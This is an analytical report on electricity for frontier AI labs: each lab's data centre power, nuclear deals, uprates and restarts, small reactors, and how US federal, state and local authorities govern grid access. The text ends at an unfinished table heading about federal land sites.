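No source gives every lab's total power on the same date. In the table below, the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 come from OpenAI, which may be biased about its rival. The other three are rough conversions of Epoch AI's compute estimates, assuming 1,000 H100 equivalents per megawatt. Site figures are for IT power in late November 2026.

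| Lab | Power at the end of 2025 | Power running now | Due by the end of 2027 | Owned or rented | Main source of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | Abilene 0.8 GW; all sites forecast at 5–6 GW by the end of 2026 | "Low double-digit" gigawatts, by its internal plan | Rented | Suppliers' grid connections, plus gas at Abilene |
| Google DeepMind | About 1.6 GW | No total published | No total; one site due to reach 2 million H100 equivalents | Owned by Google | Mostly the grid |
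| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | New Carlisle 1.0 GW; all sites forecast at 5–6 GW by the end of 2026 | No total; first part of 3.5 GW from Google and Broadcom | Mostly rented | Suppliers' grid connections and SpaceX's turbines |
| Meta | About 1.0 GW | Prometheus 0.7 GW | No total; Hyperion due around the start of 2028 | Mostly owned | The grid and gas plants |
| SpaceX (xAI) | About 0.6 GW | About 1.5 GW at Colossus 1 and 2, including capacity rented out | 1.5 GW at Colossus 2 alone; Musk's target is 10 GW of new capacity | Owned | Gas turbines on site |

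The ranking of individual sites is uncertain. Epoch AI says its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so Colossus 2 might not really be larger than New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic.

Gigawatt sites are also hard to open on time. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. If cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to IT power, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have now passed that mark and Abilene probably has. Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta probably haven't. New Carlisle relies mainly on the local utility, so a company can also get power early by finding a site where the grid can supply it.

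### Did early power lead to better models or more revenue?

xAI's early power did help it catch up in computing capacity. It rose from last place among the main labs in early 2024 to second in training capacity in September 2025, according to a SemiAnalysis chart described in La Opinión's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume tanta energía electrica* (2026). It also used that capacity for some of the largest training runs anyone has disclosed, for Grok 3 and Grok 4.

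By May 2026, SpaceX was renting all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic while training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. One likely explanation is that customers wanted Claude more than Grok, so the chips earned more running Claude. Another is that Colossus 1 contains older chips, which are less useful to SpaceX now that it has a larger and newer site. The rent is also high enough that even a lab with a very good model might accept it. The deal therefore suggests that SpaceX had more power than it needed to meet demand for Grok, but it is weak evidence of how good Grok is.

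SpaceX has gained revenue from getting power early, mainly through another company's models. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK.

Anthropic gained customers with less power than its main rival, OpenAI. It had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and spent about 42% as much on cloud computing that year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that its greater compute gave it an advantage, but by the third quarter Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", as quoted in Fortune (2026).

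Anthropic also had early power, but it got it from a cloud company and attracted less attention than Musk did. Through Amazon, it had the use of New Carlisle, which held the record for computing capacity several times between June 2025 and June 2026.

Anthropic's results after the SpaceX deal suggest that extra power raises revenue only if people want the models that run on it. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when the new capacity was only starting to arrive. In the third quarter it reached $16.8 billion, so growth slowed from nearly 150% to 45% even though Anthropic had far more chips. Thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to Anthropic's models being weaker than OpenAI's, and expected sales to recover after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The extra capacity probably still helped, because without it Anthropic would have had to turn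 away more customers.

SpaceX's advantage in renting out computing capacity may also be temporary. Anthropic can give notice on its two main agreements after January and March 2027, and its new Google and Broadcom capacity starts to arrive that year. If that capacity arrives on time, Anthropic will have less reason to pay $3.1 billion a month for SpaceX's. But if late grid connections delay it, SpaceX can probably keep charging a premium for chips that are already running.

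## What can nuclear power supply, and by when?

Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have signed contracts and options for more than 10 gigawatts of American nuclear power. Much of it comes from reactors that were already running, so buying it adds nothing to total supply, and most of the new reactors can't start running before the 2030s. The projects with announced dates should add only about 2.6 gigawatts to the grid by the end of 2029.

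### Why data centre owners want reactors

A reactor runs day and night and stops mainly to refuel, every 18 months to two years. Constellation (2026), the largest American nuclear operator, reported that its plants produced 97.2% of their maximum output in the third quarter of 2026. The figure was 93% in the second quarter, when its reactors spent more time refuelling, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). Reactors also emit no carbon dioxide as they run, which helps companies that have promised to cut their emissions.

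Plant owners like these customers too, because the customers sign long contracts, called power purchase agreements, to buy a plant's output on agreed terms. Most of these contracts for nuclear power last 15 to 25 years. Data centre owners can afford to pay well for that certainty. The law firm Pillsbury's *Nuclear-Powered Data Center Tracker* (2026) puts the price of Microsoft's contract for a reactor at Three Mile Island at about $100 per megawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt site would pay $350 million a year more at that price than at $60, and the extra would be about 4% of its yearly cost in Epoch AI's model.

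Under a power purchase agreement, the plant normally feeds the public grid rather than the buyer's data centre. The data centre, which may be in another state, still has to wait for its own grid connection. The company gets a predictable price and can say that its money supports clean power, but its data centre usually keeps the same place in the connection queue.

### Buying from plants that already run

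A data centre next to a power plant can avoid some of that wait by taking electricity before it enters the public grid. Amazon has a campus beside Susquehanna, a 2.5-gigawatt nuclear plant in Pennsylvania run by the power company Talen. In 2024, Amazon and Talen wanted to increase this direct supply. Utilities objected that the campus would still rely on the grid whenever a reactor stopped, while other customers paid for the lines.

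On 1 November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected the plan by two votes to one, with two of the five commissioners not voting. It found that the companies hadn't shown why they needed a special contract, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Constellation pushes FERC for PJM rules on co-located generation*. The decision applied only to this contract and didn't ban direct supply. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, the regional grid operator, to write general rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant.

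Talen and Amazon had meanwhile agreed on a larger deal, with the power sent over the grid. Amazon will buy up to 1,920 megawatts for $18 billion over 17 years, until 2042. If it took the full amount from the start, the price would be about $63 per megawatt-hour. The real price must be higher, because deliveries rise gradually and may not reach 1,920 megawatts until 2032. Even when a plant has run for decades, a buyer can therefore wait years for the full amount of power it contracted.

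The main objection to such deals is that they add no supply. Amazon's new data centres add demand to a grid that is already short of capacity, and buying power from an existing reactor does nothing to meet that demand. The contract itself doesn't cause a shortage, since the electricity flows into the same grid whoever pays for it.

Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, argues that existing plants have to serve data centres in "this early phase of the data economy", because nobody could build new ones in time. If every data centre had to wait for its own power plant, he told investors, "we might as well hand over the keys to China." Constellation owns the plants and profits from the contracts, but he is right about the timing. Other customers still have reason to worry, because they have to share a smaller reserve until the new plants arrive.

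A contract can also save a plant that would otherwise close. In 2017 the owner of the Clinton plant in Illinois threatened to shut it, and the state gave it a ten-year subsidy. Meta will buy Clinton's output for 20 years from mid-2027, when the subsidy ends. "It was not clear who would buy electricity from this power plant," Meta's head of energy, Urvi Parekh, told Wade and Griffin in *Meta to buy nuclear power from Constellation as AI demand soars*. But the risk of closure was greater in 2017 than it is now. Wholesale power has become much more expensive, and Walmart has signed for 176 megawatts from another Illinois reactor, so Clinton would probably have found another buyer.

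Headline figures for nuclear deals can include power that existing reactors already supply. In January 2026 Meta announced other deals for "up to 6.6 GW" by 2035. According to POWER Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power*, the power company Vistra provides 2.6 gigawatts of this from three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, and all but 433 megawatts of planned upgrades is existing capacity. The remaining 4 gigawatts would come from reactors that haven't been built. Google's October 2026 agreement with Constellation similarly includes 2,700 megawatts that add no capacity.

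### Getting more from old reactors

An uprate raises the output of a reactor that is already running. The owner installs better turbines, steam generators and digital controls, and sometimes also lets the reactor produce more heat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must confirm that the plant stays safe at the higher output. The site already has staff, cooling water and a strong grid connection, so an uprate avoids most of the delays of building a new plant.

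In the largest deal of this kind, Google and Constellation announced a 20-year contract that would support $4.3 billion of work on 11 reactors, adding 890 megawatts. Google expects the first uprate in 2028 and the last by the end of 2032, according to TechRadar's *Google signs billion-dollar deal to expand nuclear power capacity*. Amazon's contract with the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland covers 690 megawatts, of which 190 are new and due between 2030 and 2032. Constellation plans to add 30 megawatts at Clinton.

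Vistra's 433 megawatts of uprates for Meta will probably come later. According to The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*, the NRC's planning lists show Vistra applying for them between 2029 and 2032. The review and the work have to follow.

The Department of Energy (DOE) wants to speed this up with low-interest loans. In October 2026 it offered Vistra up to $4.2 billion and Constellation up to $5 billion. Constellation's loan would run for 30 years at 0.375 percentage points above the government's own borrowing cost. Both offers are conditional, and Constellation says the loan offer isn't a final decision to go ahead with any particular uprate. Adding the loan-backed capacity to the figures above would double-count some of it, because nearly all of the 1.1 gigawatts that DOE expects from Constellation would come from work that Google, Amazon and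 Meta already support.

President Trump ordered DOE in May 2025 to arrange 5 gigawatts of uprates by 2030. DOE's later programme, UPRISE, aims for 2.5 gigawatts by 2027 and 5 by 2029. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates* (2026), the department says it has already identified projects for 95% of its 5-gigawatt goal, including restarts of closed reactors. But those projects still have to be completed. The three restarts and the AI companies' uprates total about 3.8 gigawatts, and their owners expect roughly 2.6 of that to be on the grid by the end of 2029.

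Uprates could eventually provide more power. Plumer and Elliott, in *A new trend in nuclear energy*, put the potential at 6 to 8 gigawatts, the equivalent of several large reactors. After that, the owners will be able to add little more capacity at these plants.

### Reopening closed reactors

Three American reactors that closed between 2019 and 2022 are being brought back into service. Two closed because cheap gas and renewables made them unprofitable. The third, Duane Arnold in Iowa, closed because its main customer left and a storm then wrecked its cooling towers.

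| | Palisades, Michigan | Crane, Pennsylvania | Duane Arnold, Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 805 MW | 835 MW | 615 MW |
| Closed | 2022 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Owner | Holtec | Constellation | NextEra |
| Main buyer | Two rural cooperatives | Microsoft | Google |
| Federal loan or guarantee | Up to $1.52 billion | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Expected | By March 2027 | Second half of 2027 | Early 2029 |
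| Main steps left | Tests and gradual start-up | NRC permission to operate | NRC decisions, due by January 2028 |

Palisades is furthest along. Holtec, which makes storage casks for nuclear waste and had never run a reactor, bought the plant to dismantle it. Before the sale closed, the head of DOE's loan office sent Holtec's chief executive a list of possible subsidies for reopening it, according to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*. Besides the loan guarantee, the federal government has awarded $1.3 billion to the two cooperatives that will buy the power, and Michigan has given Holtec $300 million.

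Holtec first planned to generate power at Palisades in autumn 2025. Inspectors then found about 1,400 steam generator tubes with cracks that needed repair. In September 2026 a fuel assembly, one of the bundles of rods that hold the uranium, tipped 30 degrees after workers placed it in the reactor, and Holtec had to design a machine to remove it. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) reports that nearby residents called the method untested, but regulators approved it and it worked.

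Workers have since loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and closed the reactor vessel. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), they still have to finish testing the safety systems, bring the coolant to operating temperature and pressure, start the chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power step by step. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had predicted a restart by the end of November, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). Holtec no longer gives a restart date, but its contract commits it to start selling power by 1 March 2027.

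That deadline looks achievable but tight. The NRC also found that employees in two departments might be afraid to raise safety concerns. An outside team will report on this in January, according to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026). Going slowly would be better than starting a 55-year-old reactor whose staff don't report faults.

All of Palisades' output will go to the cooperatives, a Holtec spokesman says in WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026). The plant helps AI companies only indirectly, by adding supply in a region where they are competing for electricity, though news reports often describe it as a plant for AI.

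The Crane plant is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, where the other unit partly melted down in 1979. Constellation is spending $1.6 billion to restart it and will sell the output to Microsoft for 20 years. Connecting the plant to the grid risked taking longer than restarting the reactor, and some lists still give a date of mid-2028. But Crane can now take over an existing place on the grid, because in June 2026 FERC let Constellation move 760 megawatts of grid capacity rights to it from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The NRC finished its environmental review in September, and Constellation has also asked the agency for an exemption and three licence changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation says the project is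 ahead of schedule.

Duane Arnold is about two years behind the others. Google provided the early money and will take more than 90% of the power for 25 years, while a local cooperative gets about 50 megawatts. Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026) reports that Google may build a data centre beside the plant. Some residents fear higher bills. When DOE finalised its loan in September 2026, its deputy secretary, James Danly, answered that more electricity on the grid lowers rates, "all things being equal", as quoted in Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026). That condition would not hold if a new data centre used most of the reactor's output.

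Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, treats the three plants as evidence that regulators can move quickly. The plants also show that old equipment can delay a project even when the regulator doesn't. Few other restarts will follow, because owners have dismantled most other closed American reactors too far to reopen them.

### What Vogtle says about large new reactors

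The United States has finished only two large reactors that it started this century, Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners expected them to cost about $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. The reactors cost about $35 billion and opened in 2023 and 2024. Unit 3 took ten years to build, so a similar project that broke ground today would open around 2037.

Compared with the other routes, Vogtle was also very expensive:

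| Project | Cost | Capacity added | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane restart | $1.6 billion | 835 MW | $1.9 billion |
| Google and Constellation uprates | $4.3 billion | 890 MW | $4.8 billion |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | About $35 billion | About 2,230 MW | About $16 billion |

A technology company could pay Vogtle's price, since an AI data centre costs nearly twice as much per gigawatt. Most of that money buys equipment that lasts a few years, while a reactor can run for 60 or more. The bigger problem is that the company would have to commit the money a decade before it gets any electricity, without knowing the final cost. Wade and Griffin report that power producers are wary of another such project for the same reason.

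### Small reactors, from signature to operation

A small modular reactor produces up to roughly 300 megawatts, and its makers intend to build most of it in a factory. The buyer risks less money on each unit than on a large reactor, and the manufacturer should build later units faster as it gains experience. AI companies have signed several agreements for small or unusual designs, but the projects are at very different stages.

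| Project | Size | Earliest date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos, Tennessee | 50 MW | 2030 | Signed; NRC approved an earlier, smaller version in 2024 |
| Amazon and X-energy, Washington State | 320 MW, with an option for 960 | Early 2030s | Signed |
| Amazon and X-energy, Virginia | 320 MW | Early 2030s | Signed |
| Meta and Oklo, Ohio | Up to 1,200 MW | First part in 2030 | Signed, with advance payments |
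| Meta and TerraPower | 690 MW, with rights to 2,100 more | 2032 | Signed |
| TerraPower's Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | 345 MW | 2031 | NRC construction permit; under construction |

None of them is operating, and Kemmerer, the only one in the table that has a permit for its current design and is under construction, isn't part of Meta's order. Some of the agreements also commit the buyer to very little. Equinix, which rents out data centre space, paid Oklo $25 million in advance for a claim on up to 500 megawatts, and may take Oklo shares instead. The payment is about 0.3% of what 500 megawatts would cost to build at Vogtle's cost per gigawatt.

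Licensing used to be the obvious bottleneck. A developer needs the NRC's permission to build a commercial reactor and to operate it. TerraPower applied for its construction permit in March 2024, and the NRC finished its review in 18 months instead of the planned 27. TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* (2026) credits the faster review to a complete application, help from Congress and Trump's executive orders. Saving nine months is useful, but the Kemmerer plant will still take about five years to build and then needs an operating licence.

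Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025, aiming to quadruple American nuclear power by 2050. One required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to create a faster path for reactor designs that the Department of Energy (DOE) or the military has already tested. The NRC's guidance for this path took effect on 23 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

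Another of the orders asked for three new test reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Four did, and by November the year's total was seven, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). This was much faster than most people in the industry had expected. But a reactor can reach criticality while producing almost no heat. Antares has already taken apart its reactor, which was the first in DOE's pilot programme to reach criticality, and plans to run a successor at full electrical power for six months in 2027. The designs are also tiny. Radiant's Kaleidos produces about one megawatt, so a gigawatt campus would need about a thousand.

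Fuel may be a harder problem than permits. Most American reactors use uranium that is less than 5% uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Many of the new designs, including TerraPower's and X-energy's, need between 5% and 20%. For years Russia was the only commercial source of this fuel, and American companies are still building up production. TerraPower's and Oklo's reactors could in principle use other materials, including plutonium from old fuel. Shanahan (2026) points out in *Two Steps Forward for Nuclear Fuel* that Russia and France recycle old fuel but the United States doesn't. A developer that counts on recycled fuel therefore depends on a second new industry.

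The first reactor of any design also costs far more than later ones should, because engineers find design mistakes only during construction and suppliers set up production for a single order. At Kemmerer the government is sharing this risk by paying up to $2 billion of the cost. In April the lead contractor, Bechtel, which finished Vogtle, still described Kemmerer as a model it could repeat, according to POWER Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026). Bechtel pulled out five months later. TerraPower said that work would continue and that the plant was still due to enter service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026). In March TerraPower had expected to complete the plant in 2030. The later date may reflect a delay or just a different milestone, but few first reactors open early.

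### Adding up the dates

The table gives a rough count of the nuclear power that projects with announced dates will add to the American grid. It assumes that every owner will deliver what it has announced, on schedule. It also assumes that Google's 890 megawatts arrive evenly from 2028 to 2032 and the Calvert Cliffs uprate evenly from 2030 to 2032, because nobody has published a schedule for each reactor.

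| Year | What opens | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Palisades, Crane, Clinton uprate | 1,670 MW | 1,670 MW |
| 2028 | First Google uprates | 178 MW | 1,848 MW |
| 2029 | Duane Arnold, Google uprates | 793 MW | 2,641 MW |
| 2030 | Google and Amazon uprates, Kairos | 291 MW | 2,932 MW |
| 2031 | Google and Amazon uprates, Kemmerer | 586 MW | 3,518 MW |
| 2032 | Google and Amazon uprates, Meta's first two TerraPower reactors | 932 MW | 4,450 MW |

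This total excludes Oklo's Ohio site, X-energy's first two plants and Vistra's uprates because their dates are too vague. If all of them opened in full by the end of 2032, the total would rise to about 6.7 gigawatts. DOE's uprate list probably also includes about a gigawatt from other companies. A two-year delay at TerraPower alone would reduce the 2032 total by a gigawatt.

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that American AI capacity will reach 50 gigawatts by 2030. If the United States had half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, that would mean growth of about 41 gigawatts from then. The new nuclear supply due by the end of 2030 would cover about 7% of that growth. OpenAI's internal plan for 2027 alone would add roughly as much power as all the entries in the table combined.

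Nuclear looks more important in some states. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* gives loose ranges for data centre demand around 2030 that total 3.6 to 8.5 gigawatts across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa. The three restarts could meet about a quarter to two thirds of that, though much of the electricity will go to other customers.

One reactor also supplies more than enough power to train one model, since even the 425 megawatts guessed for Anthropic's next training run is about half of Crane's output. But the labs need far more power than that for their other work, and they want it now. Models trained before 2030 will therefore run mostly on gas and on plants that existed before the AI boom, including old reactors. New nuclear supply will slightly change the number of those models.

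Nuclear power will probably make even less difference to which company is ahead. In May 2026 Pillsbury's tracker listed nuclear contracts for Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but none for OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, which have all grown very fast. Anthropic may use some of this power through the data centres it rents from Amazon and Google. Meta has signed for more nuclear capacity than anyone else, and most of the capacity that has yet to be built is due after 2030.

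### The case for signing now

Advocates of these contracts can accept all of this and still defend them, because a developer can't borrow billions of dollars for a reactor that has no customer. Someone has to sign years before the power arrives. Meta's advance payments let Oklo buy fuel and prepare its site. Google's agreement with Kairos covers up to 500 megawatts because suppliers will invest more readily for a series of reactors than for one. POWER Magazine describes Meta as taking on early costs and risks that used to fall on utilities and the government. If AI companies had refused to sign until reactors were quick to build, the nuclear industry would be no further along in the 2030s than in the 2020s.

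This is a good argument for contracts that pay for new capacity, such as Google's uprates or Meta's funding for TerraPower, but a much weaker one for contracts that only buy the output of a profitable old plant.

Advocates' best evidence that reactors can be built in less than ten years comes from China. The first reactor at Zhangzhou took a little over five years, from the start of construction in October 2019 to commercial service in January 2025. The government has approved about ten new reactors a year since 2022. In one week of November 2026, World Nuclear News reported progress on Zhangzhou's fourth unit, the expansion of Tianwan, which is on course to become the world's largest nuclear plant, and the start of construction on a third reactor at Taishan.

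China's first AP1000, the American design used at Vogtle, took more than nine years to build, only about a year less than Vogtle's. Chinese builders became faster by repeating a few designs with experienced crews and suppliers, and state-owned companies could borrow cheaply throughout. The United States let its builders disperse after Vogtle and is now backing half a dozen different small designs, which makes it harder to learn through repetition. American builders could still do so if customers settle on one or two of those designs. But even at Zhangzhou's pace, a reactor that started construction in December 2026 would open in early 2032.

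## How do governments decide who gets power?

No single authority in the United States decides which data centres get power. Federal regulators set the terms for using the high-voltage grid, states control the local utilities, and counties and towns decide whether land can be used for a data centre. Most of the new federal rules for large electricity users were still proposals in December 2026. The federal government has been faster to offer its own land, and the largest project there will probably serve OpenAI. But none of these orders and leases shows that officials moved an AI company up or down a queue for the grid.

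### Who decides what

| Decision | Main authority |
|---|---|
| Wholesale power markets and the terms for using interstate transmission lines | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |
| What utilities charge their customers, which company may serve a site, and most permits for power plants | State utility commissions and environmental agencies |
| Whether a data centre may go on a piece of land | Counties, cities and towns |
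| Leases of federal land, and some permits, such as those for filling wetlands | The Energy Department, the military and other federal agencies |

The line between federal and state authority is hard to draw because a data centre is a local utility's customer but can be large enough to strain the interstate grid. In June 2026 FERC claimed exclusive authority over the terms of transmission service for large users, including the studies that determine which upgrades they need. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026), FERC left retail sales and the location and construction of projects to the states, and declined to say how much further its authority goes. Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's control.

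A project needs approval from several levels of government, so one refusal can stop it even if the other authorities support it. At Paducah in Kentucky, the federal government owns the land and chose the developers of a $100 billion data centre campus, but state regulators still have to approve the campus's electricity contract, as WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reports.

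### The federal rule on connecting large users

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to begin a rulemaking on how large users connect to the transmission system. The secretary can submit a proposal to FERC, but the commissioners decide what to do with it. Wright's proposal contained 14 principles, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, and drew more than 3,500 pages of public comments.

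On 18 June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it oversees instead of writing a national rule. It told each operator to defend its rules for large users or propose better ones. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, argued that this approach would bring lasting reform much sooner. The orders did not change any rules by themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*).

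The Energy Department welcomed FERC's orders that grid operators fix their rules (Department of Energy, 2026), although Sorg and Paullin (2026) describe the orders as less than the administration wanted. FERC Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the commission would dictate the solutions if grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026).

All six operators have now filed proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares:

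| Grid operator | How large users could connect | Who would pay for upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest) | One 12-month study, with earlier service for users that can cut their load | Separate proposals from the owners of the lines |
| SPP (central plains) | Interruptible service for up to seven years | Other customers share up to $25 million per connection point; the user pays the rest |
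| MISO (Midwest and part of the South) | Changes spread over several filings | Standard contracts to recover costs, backed by financial security |
| NYISO (New York) | Firm service, interruptible service, or no power from the grid | Agreements on cost and security |
| CAISO (most of California) | Temporary flexible connections, with local utilities in charge | Not a main part of the filing |
| ISO-NE (New England) | Firm service only for users that bring new power supply | The user, with a fee if it leaves early |

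SPP is ahead of the others because FERC approved its faster study process in January and its interruptible service in June. PJM wants its new services to start in March 2027, well before its faster study process starts.

The charges would rarely stop a frontier AI project. If a one-gigawatt campus in SPP's region needed $400 million of upgrades at a single connection point, other customers would share $25 million and the campus would pay $375 million, a little over 1% of the roughly $30 billion it costs to build. Getting power quickly matters more to an AI company than these charges, so the early, interruptible services are probably the most valuable part of these filings.

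Interruptible service has its own risks. A PJM customer would have to cut its load within five minutes of an instruction. One failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. If a one-gigawatt site had no other supply during a suspension, leaving its equipment idle would cost about $2.6 billion. SPP also proposes a service that cuts a customer off whenever the local price of electricity exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. That might suit a bitcoin miner but probably not a frontier lab, because leaving AI equipment idle costs roughly $900 for each megawatt-hour it would have used.

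### Who loses power first in an emergency

PJM expects to run short of power from 2027. It proposed that in an emergency, large new users who hadn't arranged matching power supply should be the first to lose electricity. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of this plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). FERC let PJM keep only a registry of its large users.

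FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers. But Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that he wants state regulators to write the rules. PJM covers 13 states, so 13 commissions would have to agree on an order of priority or accept that a data centre's risk of losing power depends on which state it is in.

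A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, applies to new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them when it has to cut off customers. Before doing so, the operator can also tell them to switch to their backup generators. The law makes it easier to accept large users quickly, because they will be the first to give up power if the grid runs short.

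A lab with several campuses can live with a few hours of this a year more easily than one with a single large site.

### Deposits, minimum bills and household costs

States can discourage speculative applications by charging for them. Texas's Senate Bill 6 sets a fee of at least $100,000 for the initial study and requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. A serious developer can easily afford the fee, but it adds up for someone who files dozens of applications.

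Since July 2025, Ohio's regulators have required new data centres above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio said that requests then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. A drop that large suggests that many applicants had no customer, though some of the lost requests may have been for real projects that moved to another state.

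Osmonbekov reports that utilities elsewhere are also asking developers for more money upfront. Some states, including Delaware, now require data centre developers to bring their own power, according to Arshad. These rules favour developers with strong credit, which may give young labs another reason to rent from established companies.

New data centres can raise or lower household bills. A utility has large fixed costs for its lines and plants, so a new customer that pays its full share leaves less for everyone else to cover. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle found that American states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. But other customers may pay more if the utility has to build expensive new capacity or if demand raises the price of existing supply.

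The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, has found no clear general link between data centres and household bills, though the effects in particular places could still be large. In a *Nature Energy* study that Arshad summarises, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised 2025 wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up about 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would add 6–10% to the bill if utilities passed it on in full.

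Feng and You also found that data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth on four American grids in 2025. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion in the July auction to data centres. That is about $94 per person in the region, though businesses will pay part of it.

The new federal filings would recover more of these costs from data centres, but they can't determine what households pay. FERC approves transmission costs, and state commissions then decide how to divide them among households and businesses.

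### Local refusals

A town can block a data centre even if the grid has room for it. On 3 November 2026 people in ten US states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry lost 40 of them. Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes exaggerate the opposition somewhat, because people seldom organise a ballot measure to support a data centre. But polls also show that a majority is opposed. In a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center last summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, as did 70% of those under 30. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that opposition had risen sharply in about four months.

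A refusal usually harms the developer more than the AI company. A lab that rents from several cloud providers can rent elsewhere, while the developer may have spent years assembling one site. But if enough places refuse, the remaining sites will become more expensive for everyone, and companies that already have permission to expand will have an advantage. Local governments generally can't apply their zoning rules to federal land, which makes that land more attractive as opposition grows.

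### Federal permits and old power plants

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure". It told agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them, and to make federal land available. A project can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand or its sponsor commits at least $500 million.

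The order can speed up only federal approvals. A data centre on private land that buys electricity from the local utility may need few of these. The order also can't overrule a state commission or a county, or shorten the wait for a transformer.

In June, the Permitting Council (2026) added a large data centre campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, to FAST-41, its federal programme for coordinating permits and publishing a timetable for them. The campus is the first project in the programme's computing category. Its developer, SB Energy, asked for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit. FAST-41 doesn't waive any legal requirement, but a public timetable makes it harder for an agency to leave an application waiting.

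The Energy Department has also kept old plants running. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a plant to operate in an emergency, and Wright has used 90-day orders to stop planned closures. In May 2025 he issued orders for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, about a week before it was due to close, and for two oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania. He renewed both orders later that year. Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost of roughly the first four months at $80 million, which customers across the region share.

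These orders preserve supply that growing regions may need, but they don't reserve any of it for AI companies. Critics question whether a plant closure planned years in advance is an emergency. Even if Wright is correct about the risk, repeated 90-day orders are an awkward way to run an old plant, because its owner can't plan staffing and repairs more than a few months ahead.

### Who is getting federal land

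In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and Savannah River in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*). The biggest project has gone to Portsmouth, which wasn't among the four. The Army has chosen developers for two of its own sites.

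| Site | Companies chosen | How the government chose them | Planned size | Progress |
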